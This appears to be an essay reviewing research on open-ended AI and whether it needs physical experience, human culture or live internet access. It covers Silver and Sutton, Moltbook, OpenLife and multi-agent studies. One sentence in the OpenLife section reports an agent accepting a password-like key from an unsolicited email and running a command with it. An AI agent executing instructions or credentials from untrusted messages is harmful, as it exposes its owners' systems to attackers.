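Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, want AI to have much more contact with the world and rely much less on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI has nearly used up the high-quality human data that can improve a strong system, and that imitation alone is unlikely to make it more capable than people. They want agents that learn from long, continuous streams of their own experience.

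In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton object mainly to rewards based on human prejudgement, where an expert rates an answer before anyone has tried it. The agent earns no reward for a strategy the expert undervalues, so it can't get far ahead of the expert. Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. For example, someone could bake a cake from an assistant's recipe and report how it tasted. A fitness assistant's rewards could depend on heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's occasional feedback could adjust how the system combines these signals.

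Silver and Sutton argue that human data contains human mistakes. An agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond those ideas by forming hypotheses and running experiments. Without such tests, they write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

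This is convincing for physics but not for mathematics, as Silver and Sutton's own example shows. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and produced about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton count this as experience, although it all took place inside a computer. They also accept measurements from a materials simulator as grounded rewards. Their notion of grounding therefore allows simulation but excludes a rater's opinion.

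People still have a role in Silver and Sutton's proposal. The person who tastes the cake is part of the agent's environment, as a dog's owner is part of the dog's. Silver and Sutton would give the agent less human material to start with, but have it act more and take in more information, including from people.

Physical reality and human culture are separate requirements, and a system can have either without the other. A laboratory robot that learned only from its own experiments would have rich physical contact but almost no culture, while a language model that reads the live web has plenty of culture but almost no physical contact. Physical experience also takes time. Silver and Sutton point out that nobody can complete drug trials overnight, and they suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI that improves itself.

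Since the essay appeared, Sutton and his co-author have gone in different directions, and Sutton has founded Oak Lab with Javed. *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, reports that the two consider the world far more complex than any simulator and call synthetic data "a big mistake".

Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion and is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Its backers describe a plan that sounds much closer to simulation than the essay does. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* says the agent will use no pretraining or imitation and will learn "in a world built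 to teach it". *Ineffable Intelligence*, by Lightspeed, another investor, refers to interaction with "engineering environments". According to rustj, in *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver told *WIRED* in April 2026 that the next major advance would come from systems that learn through action, trial and error, and simulated experience.

Investors' descriptions are weak evidence about a research plan, and none of them rules out physical contact later. If they are accurate, though, the company is betting that an agent needs neither human data nor, at least at first, the real world. The agent would still start with some human input, because people have to decide what a world built for teaching contains, just as they decided the rules of chess.

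### Unknowns that have no probabilities

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim about what training in any prepared world leaves out. It starts from the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. A roll of a die is a risk, because we can list the outcomes and give each a probability. Knightian uncertainty covers events that nobody can list. Before anyone had invented the wheel, no one could have estimated the probability of its invention, because describing the event would have meant inventing the wheel.

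They argue that machine learning developers mostly collect as many situations as they can think of, train one system on all of them, and hope that it generalises to the rest. Even methods that teach an agent to adapt to new tasks usually draw those tasks from a range that the developers chose. Generalising can also be the wrong response. An agent that has learned to identify safe mushrooms by their size and shape should avoid an unfamiliar kind, even if it falls between two edible ones.

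Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps away counts about 1/23,000 as much as the same disaster now, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid it. Training also tends to consist of separate episodes, and a robot may wear out its motors to finish slightly faster because the next episode starts with new ones.

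Lehman and colleagues contrast this with evolution, which diversifies and filters. Species are in effect different bets on how to survive. Each one's adaptations create new problems for the others, so species keep facing situations that nothing prepared them for. Lineages that can't cope die out, over periods with no fixed end. Zebra mussels, which reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks, thrived in waters where their ancestors had never lived.

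A sceptic can deny that such uncertainty exists. The economist Milton Friedman thought we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues challenge this view by asking how a cave dweller could estimate the year in which someone would invent a computer chip. People can also prepare for events they can't describe, though a sceptic who accepts the distinction might doubt it. For example, extra fuel on an airliner helps in many emergencies that its crew never imagined.

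The success of large language models is a harder objection. Lehman and colleagues grant that training on very broad data covers much of ordinary life, and they call the models' remaining failures a moving target. Some of the fragility they described in early 2025 may already be gone. Their theoretical point would still hold, because fixing known failures can't show how a system will handle a situation nobody has thought of.

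None of this shows that an agent needs the real world. Lehman and colleagues favour artificial life as one remedy, meaning simulated worlds where many creatures compete and evolve, though they say nobody yet knows how to build one that keeps producing novelty for long. The mussels also suggest that a sufficiently rich world can prepare its inhabitants for a different one, since they coped with the Great Lakes after evolving elsewhere. But the example calls for caution, because people notice the species that invade and seldom the ones that arrive and die. The lakes also shared their physics and much of their biology with the mussels' old home, and a generated world might not have that much in common with the real one.

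### Uses that nobody can list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that no algorithm can find new uses for things the way organisms do. They call these uses affordances, a term from psychology for what an environment offers to a creature with particular abilities and goals. Kauffman's usual example is a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. The list has no end, and nobody can deduce the next use from the ones before it. They argue that an algorithm can only work within a space of possibilities that somebody has defined in advance, while organisms can find uses outside it because they have to keep themselves alive and so have goals of their own.

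If the argument is right, contact with the physical world wouldn't help an algorithm, because an algorithm attached to cameras and robot arms is still an algorithm. The argument therefore isn't evidence that open-ended AI needs such contact.

Thompson's experiment suggests that something is wrong with the argument, or at least with its application to machines that act. His evolutionary program was an ordinary algorithm with no list of things that a cell on the chip could do. It proposed strings of 1,800 bits, kept the ones that worked, and so found a use for cells that weren't connected to the output. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that the new use came from the silicon and that Thompson supplied the goal. That is fair, but it implies that an algorithm and a piece of the world can together find uses that nobody had listed.

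A language model could in principle write down any use that fits on a page, so listing uses is less of an obstacle than some suppose. It is harder to recognise the good ones, which usually requires trying them.

An AI without access to the physical world has to look for new uses of a screwdriver in a simulator, and the uses it can find depend on how the simulator represents the screwdriver. If the screwdriver is only an object labelled "turns screws", the AI can't use it to hold a door open. If the simulator stores its shape, stiffness and friction, the AI can wedge a door with it even if no programmer thought of that use. But if the simulator leaves out electricity, the AI can't discover that the blade can bridge two terminals and start a car. The value of a spear made from a screwdriver also depends on whether people nearby want the fish it could catch.

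## Human culture as a source and judge of novelty

Human culture can supply an open-ended system with material, such as stories, techniques and unsolved problems. It can also determine which of the system's products are interesting. For example, the idea of a spear comes from human culture, as does much of the demand for fish.

A system can draw on human culture for material without having people judge its output, or have human judges without much material. A composer who lives alone with a thousand scores has plenty of material but no audience. A program that generates random tunes for a crowd to vote on has human judges but draws on almost no existing music. A language model cut off from people after pretraining is in the composer's position, except that its training data also includes many reviews.

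### The experiential argument

Hughes and colleagues call open-endedness an experiential process because what counts as novel depends on what the observer expects at that moment, and every artifact changes those expectations. A reader's first locked-room mystery is baffling, but by the twentieth the reader knows which tricks to look for. A writer who wants to keep surprising that reader has to respond to the previous nineteen. Nobody could choose the right twentieth book for a dataset in advance without knowing how the reader would react to the others.

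They prefer the scientific method instead, in which people make a guess, test it and write down the result, so that they can design each experiment in response to the last.

A sealed system that keeps running can respond in this way too. In the formal definition, the observer learns only from the system's own artifacts, and the sealed system has all of these. It could contain a copy of the observer's learning process, give the copy the same sequence of artifacts, and choose a next artifact that is surprising but learnable to the copy. Hughes and colleagues suggest something similar, a "proxy observer" inside the system that steers it towards what the outside observer will find novel. A language model like the judge in OMNI-EPIC may be a better proxy than the prediction errors that steered AdA's training.

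But real people also learn from everything else around them, and no proxy inside the machine can track that. A system sealed in October 2026 could prove the Riemann hypothesis the following January without being able to know that someone outside had already proved it. Scientists routinely make major discoveries independently and almost simultaneously, as Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) note in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a review of research on groups of people and AI. A sealed system that starts from the same written culture as everyone else will tend to take the same next steps, so many of its findings may already be known by the time anyone looks. The experiential argument therefore holds for human observers even in mathematics, where a closed loop has no shortage of information. How much it matters depends on how fast the outside world is changing.

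### Picbreeder and the judges it needed

Picbreeder, a website that Jimmy Secretan, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues described in 2008, gave its users almost no material and relied on their judgement. A visitor saw a page of small images, each drawn by a tiny neural network that turned a pixel's position into a shade. The visitor picked the most appealing ones, and the program made altered copies of them. People could publish the results for others to breed further. Starting from simple blobs and gradients, users eventually bred recognisable faces, butterflies and cars.

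Picbreeder's users did not have to aim for any of these images. Stanley bred a car from another user's image of an alien's face after noticing that the eyes had begun to look like wheels. A program that scored every image by its resemblance to a car would probably have discarded the face. Hughes and colleagues cite Picbreeder as an example of how people could drive an open-ended system, but add that a complete solution would also have to bring unexpected and important artifacts to people's attention.

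If a frozen model of human taste could replace Picbreeder's users, a sealed system could judge its own output. But what people seem to prefer depends on how we measure it. Artbreeder, a later website with much more powerful image generators, holds daily "remix parties", in which users turn a starting image, and one another's images, into new ones. Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, analysed 130,882 images from 368 of these parties. They measured how unusual an image was by training a statistical model on half the parties and applying it to the other half. An image one standard deviation more unusual than average got about 4% more likes and about 1% fewer remixes. These effects are small but opposite, so a judge trained on likes would steer a system differently from one trained on remixes.

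Living judges did not keep the parties' images varied either. Youngblood and colleagues report that images became simpler and more alike as the parties went on, and drifted towards common themes such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture. The estimated drift is slight. An image entered one standard deviation later in a party was about a hundredth of a standard deviation less unusual, after accounting for its parent images. The site also told users to keep some aspect of the original, which discourages big departures.

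Some evidence suggests that a model can do the judging, at least for a while. The review by Youngblood and colleagues describes an experiment in which people and AI took turns developing code. The AI raters inflated their scores and preferred AI output, yet replacing a human selector with an AI one did not make the results worse as long as a person still wrote the instructions. This suggests that people mattered more for writing instructions than for judging. But standards for code are more stable than standards for comedy, and a short experiment can't show how well an AI judge that is never updated would match people's taste after five years.

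### Why people call human culture open-ended

Researchers on open-ended evolution used to have only one natural example to study, the evolution of genes, but James Borg and colleagues have argued that human culture is a second. Culture is powerful because it combines learning from others with independent discovery, two abilities that Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*. A population needs independent discovery to produce anything new, and it needs learning from others to keep those discoveries from one generation to the next.

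*TerraLingua*, a study of a simulated society of language models, breaks accumulation down further. People have to pass ideas on accurately, keep the changes that help, and then refine or recombine them. Together these steps produce lineages, such as the one from cart to carriage to car. Without accurate copying, a clever design is lost when its inventor dies.

The Youngblood review also distinguishes between searching a space of possibilities and changing the space. Most cultural change consists of small modifications, with an occasional reorganisation. The review's example is the painter Piet Mondrian, whose late work changed under the influence of jazz rhythms. Rearranging his earlier grids would not necessarily have led to this change. The review considers changing the space the hardest kind of change for machines to make alone, and suggests that it may need contact with the physical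 environment. It also holds that machines can prompt such changes in people. The Go program AlphaGo led professionals to re-examine old judgements about which arrangements of stones are strong.

Human culture can narrow as well. Variety tends to fall as a population concentrates on refining what already works. In four centuries of recorded Go games, the variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was declining well before AlphaGo, as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. Superhuman programs caused only a modest, short disruption. Similarly, in experiments with groups of people, fully connected groups quickly settle on the same solution, while partly connected groups keep enough variety to reach complex inventions that the others never find.

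Variety depends heavily on how a population is organised, and the makers of a sealed computer can organise the population inside it however they choose.

### Agents that learn from earlier agents

Cook and colleagues tested whether reinforcement-learning agents could accumulate culture without human data. In the simplest of their three tasks, an agent has to work out a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. In another, it has to discover the order in which to visit coloured goals on a small grid, seeing only the nine squares in front of it.

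In one version of the experiment, the agent trains alongside an oracle that knows the answer but sometimes errs, so the agent learns to watch others without always copying them. The oracle is always visible on the first try and never on the last, which forces the agent to finish on its own. At test time, the best agent of the previous generation replaces the oracle, and the network's weights stay fixed while its memory changes as it practises. In the other version, each generation is a new network that trains from scratch alongside its predecessors.

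A fair comparison gives a single agent the same total experience as all the generations combined, so ten generations that practise for 1,000 steps each are compared with one agent that practises for 10,000. The generations did better on every task, without being rewarded for imitating. This is good evidence that cultural accumulation doesn't require people. But a hidden sequence is finite, so an agent that knows all of it has nothing left to add. The researchers also chose the tasks and rewards, so the agents never had to judge what was worth discovering.

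*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, left that question more open. Its agents, built on language models, live on a grid where they must find food to survive. They can talk, trade energy, reproduce and write texts that stay on the grid after they die. They have no assigned goal. Because the models never change, the population can become more complex only through what its agents leave behind.

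The team saw agents develop cooperative norms and a division of labour, try to set up governments, and build on earlier texts in branching lineages. Runs turned out differently, and the team traced some of the differences to particular inventions. They attribute these results to scarcity and lasting artifacts, which earlier simulated societies mostly lacked. Other researchers had put language models in a simulated town, for example, but its roles and surroundings hardly changed.

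A society of agents that had never encountered human writing would provide stronger evidence. These agents were trained on a vast amount of it, no doubt including many constitutions, so an agent that proposes a government may be inventing the idea or recalling it. The interpretation of the records has a similar problem. *TerraLingua* uses other language models, called an AI Anthropologist, to interpret them, and a model trained on the same texts as the agents will easily recognise a government. The paper therefore supports the idea that a sealed population can elaborate on human culture, but it provides little evidence about whether such a population could do without that culture.

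### Language models with only each other to talk to

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a language model talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic, goal or reward. They did this three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models used a growing range of words, but the meaning of what they said stayed close to where it began.

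To measure this, the researchers converted each block of ten rounds into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared blocks by cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way. Over the last 500 rounds, the average distance from the first block was only 0.19. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length were more diverse, by 0.14 on this measure.

The researchers call this semantic collapse, which is a little strong for what happened within each run. They also measured the breadth of meaning in equal amounts of text from early and late in the conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it fell by 0.02. That drop is small next to the gap between models and Reddit users, who scored 0.31 higher on the same kind of measure.

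Thirteen kinds of remedy did not reliably help. They included different personas, direct instructions to be diverse, groups of up to ten agents, mixtures of models from different companies, and bursts of random noise every 30 rounds. Raising one model's temperature from 0 to 2, which makes its word choice more random, multiplied its vocabulary 36-fold but reduced its semantic diversity from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model with rewards for diversity did make separate runs differ from one another, but because each run ended up repeating different nonsense.

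A single model talking to itself levelled off in much the same way, so agreement between agents can't be the only cause. Kong and colleagues suspect that text already in a conversation makes similar text more likely to follow. In one small model, the components that find an earlier passage and repeat what came after it grew stronger over the rounds.

Schaul's imagined circle of philosophers would need feedback to improve. These models had none, so their failure doesn't refute him, but it does show that conversation alone won't supply the missing feedback. Three runs per remedy could also easily miss a moderate benefit.

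### Networks that mix people and AI

Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, compared how networks of people, AI and a mixture of the two developed a story. Each network was a five-by-five grid, and every position started with the same story, about a man called John who panics over a lost key that his cat has been playing with. In each of 25 rounds, the person or AI at each position chose a story from a neighbouring position and elaborated on it. In one network, 625 people took one turn each. In another, the language model GPT-4o took every turn, and in the third, 254 people and GPT-4o shared the turns.

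Other people then rated the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. Stories from the AI-only network averaged 3.57, compared with 2.48 for the human-only network and 2.33 for the mixed one. The AI-only stories were also the most varied at first, but their diversity fell by 0.034 from the first five rounds to the last five, as GPT-4o kept returning to space and dreams. The mixed network's diversity rose by 0.098 and ended highest. People tended to keep John, the cat and the keys, while GPT-4o replaced them with something new, and this combination made the stories more varied.

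This is one of the few direct tests of adding people to an AI population, so its weaknesses matter. Twenty-five positions over 25 rounds make 625 stories, so each condition was a single network and luck could have shaped the outcome. The researchers measured diversity by how many distinctive words the stories shared, but Kong and colleagues found that vocabulary can grow while meaning stays the same. The people-only network was also the least varied on average, so people don't always bring variety.

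*Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, a larger follow-up with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots, answers some of this. The mixed networks again had the highest diversity, and this time their stories were also highly creative. People in mixed networks wrote more varied stories than people who interacted only with other people. Networks that combined different AI models, such as GPT and Claude, got part of the benefit without any people. This suggests that people contribute partly by being different from the AI, and that a sealed system could get some of the same effect by including several unlike models.

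People can also preserve what machines discover. In another experiment that the Youngblood review describes, three reinforcement-learning agents in the first generation used a counterintuitive strategy that only one person in 600 had found alone. The strategy spread to people and persisted through four more generations that included no machines.

### Moltbook

These experiments are short, and the researchers designed the networks. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026, offers a much larger and messier case. People set up the agents and give them instructions and source material, but the site is meant for agents to talk to each other. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, collected 13.5 million posts and comments that 181,585 agents produced in just under five months. They analysed the 30,076 agents that ran on a regular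 schedule and had written at least ten items.

They again used vectors and cosine distance. Two unrelated posts by different Reddit users are about 0.89 apart. For an agent that wrote $n$ items in a week, the main measure of its variety is the average distance $d$ between every pair of them:

$$D_{\text{within}}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(x_i,x_j).$$

An agent that posted the same text twice and then something unrelated would have distances of 0, 0.89 and 0.89, giving a score of 0.59. A second measure, of how distinctive an agent is, averages the distance from each of its items to the five most similar items by other agents in the same week. A third makes the same comparison with posts by Reddit users.

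The agents' posts were much less varied than people's. In one week, the average distance between two posts by the same author was 0.49 for agents and 0.79 for Reddit users. Agents also resembled one another more, with an average distance of 0.32 from their nearest neighbours, compared with 0.50 for Reddit users. An agent's variety fell by about 0.013 a week over its first four weeks. A change affecting the whole site can't explain this decline, because older agents were also less varied than younger ones in the same calendar week. The evidence that agents became more alike as they aged is weaker, because that comparison between ages was too imprecise to rule out no change.

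At that rate an agent loses about 0.04 between its first week and its fourth, while the gap between agents and Reddit users is 0.30, so most of the narrowness was there from the start. The agents' posts were also slightly further from Reddit posts than Reddit users' posts were from each other's, so the agents weren't becoming more like ordinary people.

About one in eight agents ranked in the top fifth for both variety and distinctiveness. The researchers could follow 365 of these agents for at least four weeks, and 294 of them showed no significant decline in rank on either measure.

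To find out why, the researchers interviewed the owners of 11 agents, some highly novel and others more typical. Owners of the more varied agents tended to value novelty for its own sake and to give their agents a broad range of material. One let his agent range over books, personal experience and ideas, and said, "I gave my agent a library card". Another started his agent on food affordability, then widened its subject to finance after noticing that it kept replying to the same kinds of post. The owners of the most distinctive agents drew on their own peculiar interests, and one gave his agent material on theology, slug biology and an invented religion. Owners of less varied agents also noticed repetition but minded it less. One cared mainly about earning points on the site, and another wanted his agents to be consistent.

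A survey of 53 owners partly supports this. Among owners of agents with above-average variety, 24 of 35 said they judged their agent partly by its originality, compared with 7 of 18 of the others. This difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual threshold if one of the 24 had answered differently. The two groups changed their agents' settings about equally often, but owners of varied agents were much more likely to have last changed the model settings, tools or information sources (39% against 6%), while the others more often adjusted the agent's memory.

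Novel agents may also increase the diversity of what other agents write. In weeks when a community had a larger share of novel agents, its other agents wrote more varied posts. The effect is small, about a third of one percent more diversity for each extra percentage point of novel agents.

All of this evidence is correlational. The researchers picked agents by how novel they already were and then asked their owners what they had done, instead of assigning some owners to supply odd material and others not to. Some owners may have started to care about originality because their agents were interesting. The agents also run on different models, and the researchers could not separate the models' effects from the owners' influence. An agent with a narrow job will write narrow posts whatever its owner values, and Moltbook doesn't record whether owners wrote some posts themselves. The 11 interviewees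 were all men, mostly with technical backgrounds, and the researchers had told several of them beforehand that their agents stood out.

The decline is better supported than the explanation for the exceptions. Most Moltbook agents narrowed even though the platform has scale, some autonomy and owners with many different aims. This is some evidence against the optimistic idea in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) that large societies of agents with their own goals could supply the diversity that single models lack. Thousands of owners could also send in material throughout, so contact with people doesn't prevent narrowing unless the people send in something different.

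### Training, prompting or isolation

A defender of sealed systems could argue that these agents are dull because of how developers train and prompt them, and that letting in more of the world would treat the wrong problem. There is a good case for this. Developers adjust chatbots to produce answers that human raters like, and Lai and colleagues summarise work by several groups who found that this reduces the variety of what models write. One group compared more than 70 models and attributed the similarity of their answers to this training. Wenger and Kenett gave three standard creativity tasks to 102 people and 22 language models, as PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* recounts, and found the models' answers far more alike than the people's. Those models had not spent weeks isolated with their own output, yet they were similar from the first answer, like the agents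 on Moltbook.

Some remedies also need no outside contact. One group recovered diversity by having a model write out several possible answers with their probabilities, instead of only the likeliest one. The Youngblood review mentions a system that sustained exploration by combining a language model with evolutionary search and explicit rules for blending ideas. Much of the problem may come from many people drawing ideas from the same model. In one brainstorming study, people invented toys from a brick and a fan, and 94% of the ideas they came up with using ChatGPT overlapped with others. Nine people separately named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In another study, each person's own ideas were as varied with ChatGPT as with another tool, but the ideas of the group as a whole became more alike.

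Kong and colleagues give the best reason for doubt. They tried versions of models with relaxed safety training and reduced one model's tendency to agree by 58%, but neither change broadened the conversations. However, the relaxed models had still been trained as chatbots, so this doesn't test a model that never had such training. The failure of thirteen remedies is discouraging but not conclusive.

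The comparison with Reddit also involves two differences at once. Reddit users are people, and they are in contact with the world through things like work and the news. Either difference might explain their greater variety. The people in Shiiku's experiment also had their own lives to draw on, but each had only a few sentences about John and his key to work from, and their network was the least varied of the three.

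A cleaner experiment would run three groups of identical agents with identical prompts. One group would receive nothing new, one would receive a steady supply of old human writing that the researchers had held back from training, and one would receive the same amount of writing from that day. If the second group stayed as varied as the third, a sealed system could rely on a large enough archive, at least until it had read everything. If only the third group kept people interested, the system would need current human culture, because its audience's interests had changed. None of these studies made that comparison.

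## Agents placed on the open internet

An agent with live internet access can read what people have just written, and it can post, trade and ask questions. In 2022 Jiang and colleagues suggested the internet as a place where an AI system could keep learning indefinitely. Few researchers have left agents online for long without an assigned task, and the trials so far provide more evidence about practical obstacles than about open-endedness.

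### From exploration to the internet

In reinforcement learning, exploration usually means trying uncertain actions so that the agent does not settle for the first strategy that works. Jiang and colleagues extend the term to the choice of what data to learn from. They point out that fixed datasets always leave something out and go out of date. A fixed simulator has the same weakness. An agent exploring it can change how often it meets each situation, but it cannot meet one that the simulator does not produce. Adjustable settings widen the range of situations, but learning still levels off eventually.

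Collecting data while the system is in use doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose a shopping assistant finds good deals on Amazon. It visits Amazon more often, its developers retrain it on those visits, and it gets better at using Amazon, until it never looks at another shop. Jiang and colleagues call this the bootstrap problem. The assistant has reached settings $\theta^*$ for which

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta^*)}[\mathcal{L}(Z,\theta)].$$

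Here $\mathcal{D}(\theta^*)$ is the data that an assistant with those settings collects, $Z$ is one item of it and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The settings are the best ones for the data they produce, so retraining on that data does not change them.

The learner therefore has to seek out data that it would not otherwise come across. Jiang and colleagues would have it pick the task $m$ with the highest value of

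$$C(m,\pi)+\alpha_D\sum_i\Delta_D(m,m_i)-\sum_k\alpha_k\,\Delta_G(m,m_k).$$

The first term is how much the current agent $\pi$ could learn from the task. The second rewards distance from the best tasks found so far, and the third penalises distance from examples of tasks people want done. The $\alpha$s are weights. With one best task, one example and weights of 1, another Amazon page might score 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1, and a page of random symbols 0.2 + 1.0 − 1.1 = 0.1. An unfamiliar bookshop might score 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, so the assistant goes there.

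Finally, the tasks have to come from a source that keeps growing and resembles the real world. Jiang and colleagues reject games such as Minecraft, because nobody would trust an expert Minecraft player to drive a car. They call the internet "one viable candidate" and a robot exploring the physical world another.

The argument against fixed data is convincing, but it doesn't show that agents need the internet specifically. The search that Jiang and colleagues describe is over programs, which a sealed computer can also write and run, as OMNI-EPIC did. Their argument needs the internet only because the tasks should matter to people, and a large stock of human text already provides much of the information about what does. Live access has a clearer advantage for things that change, such as websites and products. Jiang and colleagues also claim that an agent freely exploring the internet would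 necessarily develop general intelligence. Their own example of a shopping assistant counts against this, since the assistant was on the web when it got stuck.

They propose alternating live use with simulation. Developers would collect the assistant's failures, add them to its datasets and simulator, and retrain it there.

### Tierra on a network

The biologist Thomas Ray had tried something similar in the 1990s. In his program Tierra, small programs copied themselves on a simulated computer, with occasional mutations, and competed for memory and processor time. Parasites and social behaviour evolved, but every run eventually stopped producing anything new. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) blamed the simplicity of a single machine, where a program of 20 to 60 bytes would beat any more elaborate rival because it copied itself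 faster.

Ray proposed running Tierra in the background on thousands of volunteers' computers, where the organisms would live on spare processor time. The amount of spare time would vary with the owners' habits, so an organism that could sense conditions and move would have an advantage. He imagined organisms migrating around the planet every day to stay on the night side, where people were asleep. After that, he expected the organisms to become one another's environment, as in rain forests on white sand, where most species have adapted to other species rather than to the sand.

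The organisms would have had very little contact with the internet. They could run only on the simulated computer, and software that did not evolve would carry their messages between machines. They could sense how busy a participating machine was but could not read a web page.

Ray and his collaborators ran three tests of a few days each between November 1996 and January 1997, on about 140 machines in Japan, the United States and Europe. They started with an organism that had two types of cell, one for copying and one for comparing machines. Within about a day, natural selection usually eliminated the comparing cells, and organisms that moved at random took over. The sensing code turned out to be faulty. *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation* reports that once the code worked, organisms with both cell types survived indefinitely, but no new types appeared.

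That changed in later runs. Ray's *Evolution of Complexity* described sensing cells that had divided their work between two groups, which raised the number of cell types from two to three. Ray and Hart's *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (1999) also found that the organisms had evolved various ways to forage for processor time. Blakeslee's *New York Times* article, *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, covered a run that used 150 computers.

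The plan for thousands of machines had still not been carried out in July 1999. Ray and Hart (1999) explained in *Tierra Tutorial* that they had not released the network version to the public because bandwidth was too limited and they could not control who joined.

A third cell type made the organisms more complex, but this fell far short of the explosion of new forms that Ray hoped for. It is also unclear how much the network contributed, because the organisms and their programming language had changed too. Ray had already simulated a small version of the network, so a sealed system could probably generate the same uneven supply of processor time. He acknowledged that evolution might work less well in computers than in chemistry.

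### OpenLife

Masumori and colleagues want to move artificial life out of worlds whose rules and resources researchers have designed. They argue that language models with memory, tools, internet access and a means of payment can now live among people and other software in a world that nobody has scripted. Because that world has no fixed objective, they think a numerical reward is unsuitable. In OpenLife, a language model instead judges each agent's experiences in words, and the agent can use the lessons to revise text files that it reads whenever it wakes. The model's weights never change, so OpenLife tests what agents do online, not whether live experience could train a better model.

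The six agents had no assigned tasks. Two ran on Claude, two on Gemini, one on GPT and one on a smaller open model. Each had a memory and a budget. Every call to an agent's model reduced its budget, and running out of money counted as death. The published record covers about twelve weeks, ending in mid-June 2026.

One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another animated artificial-life models in text characters. The first agent, sami, wrote essays, and it made a small game largely because a stranger had asked for one in a forum comment. The agents also learned from bad experiences online. After one of them accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it, the agents began recording how much they trusted each contact.

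Each run began with a balance of $600, and no agent earned enough to support itself before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. Around day 79, sami published a book of its essays, and on day 85 a stranger bought it for $5, the only income any of the agents had earned on its own.

One trend in the agents' behaviour looks more promising. At first, nearly all their messages on Discord, a chat service, were replies, but the share they started themselves grew until it made up most of the total. A message counted as self-started if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes.

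The agents also became easier to tell apart. Masumori and colleagues converted the agents' self-directed writing into vectors and calculated a silhouette score. If $a$ is a text's average distance from the same agent's other texts, and $b$ is its average distance from those of the most similar other agent, the text scores

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The average was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level through June. In Discord conversations it remained near zero, because the agents converged on a shared style.

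### How much the trial can support

A change to the agents' instructions is a simpler explanation for the rise in self-started messages than life in the open world. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed an instruction telling the agents that they had no independent goals, along with the original software's behavior of staying silent when idle. They told the agents instead that they were artificial life living in the real world. Self-started activity then climbed steeply. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the agents' own development from the effect of this change.

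Such instructions also mattered in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025), which gave a 4-billion-parameter model access to a folder of files and let it set its own tasks. The agent explored the folder only when its instructions encouraged it to, and then often read the same files repeatedly. Without suggestions from a person, it wrote a calculator, a password generator and several programs for checking perfect and square numbers, all common exercises in training data. Occasional suggestions led to more novel tasks, but the effect soon faded because the agent did not save the advice. This agent was far weaker than those in OpenLife, so it can't show how they would behave without internet access.

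The growing differences between the agents are harder to dismiss. They ran on different models, but that alone does not explain why the score began near zero and then rose. However, the score can rise because each agent's writing becomes less varied. Suppose all six write about everything, so that $a$ and $b$ are both 0.6 and the score is zero. If each then settles on one subject, $a$ might fall to 0.3 while $b$ stays at 0.6, and the score would rise to 0.5. Even six agents that each repeated themselves endlessly could get a high score. The Moltbook study measured variety within each agent as well as distinctiveness, and OpenLife needs both measures too.

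People also kept the agents running by creating accounts, repairing failures and adding features, often at the agents' request. Masumori and colleagues defend this as part of their method because they wanted to discover what such an agent needs, which a fixed system would not reveal. This is a reasonable way to develop a new kind of agent, but it makes the results a poor test of the internet's effect, especially without a comparison group that had no internet access.

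The agents had only partial access to the internet, because many sites require a phone number or a test meant to exclude machines. Their failure to earn a living may therefore be due as much to these barriers as to the agents, although Masumori and colleagues also found that their agents were much worse at choosing useful problems than at solving assigned ones. Nobody measured whether the agents' work stayed novel and learnable to an observer, so a thousand pieces of music could be a growing body of work or small variations on one piece.

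### Live training or better simulation

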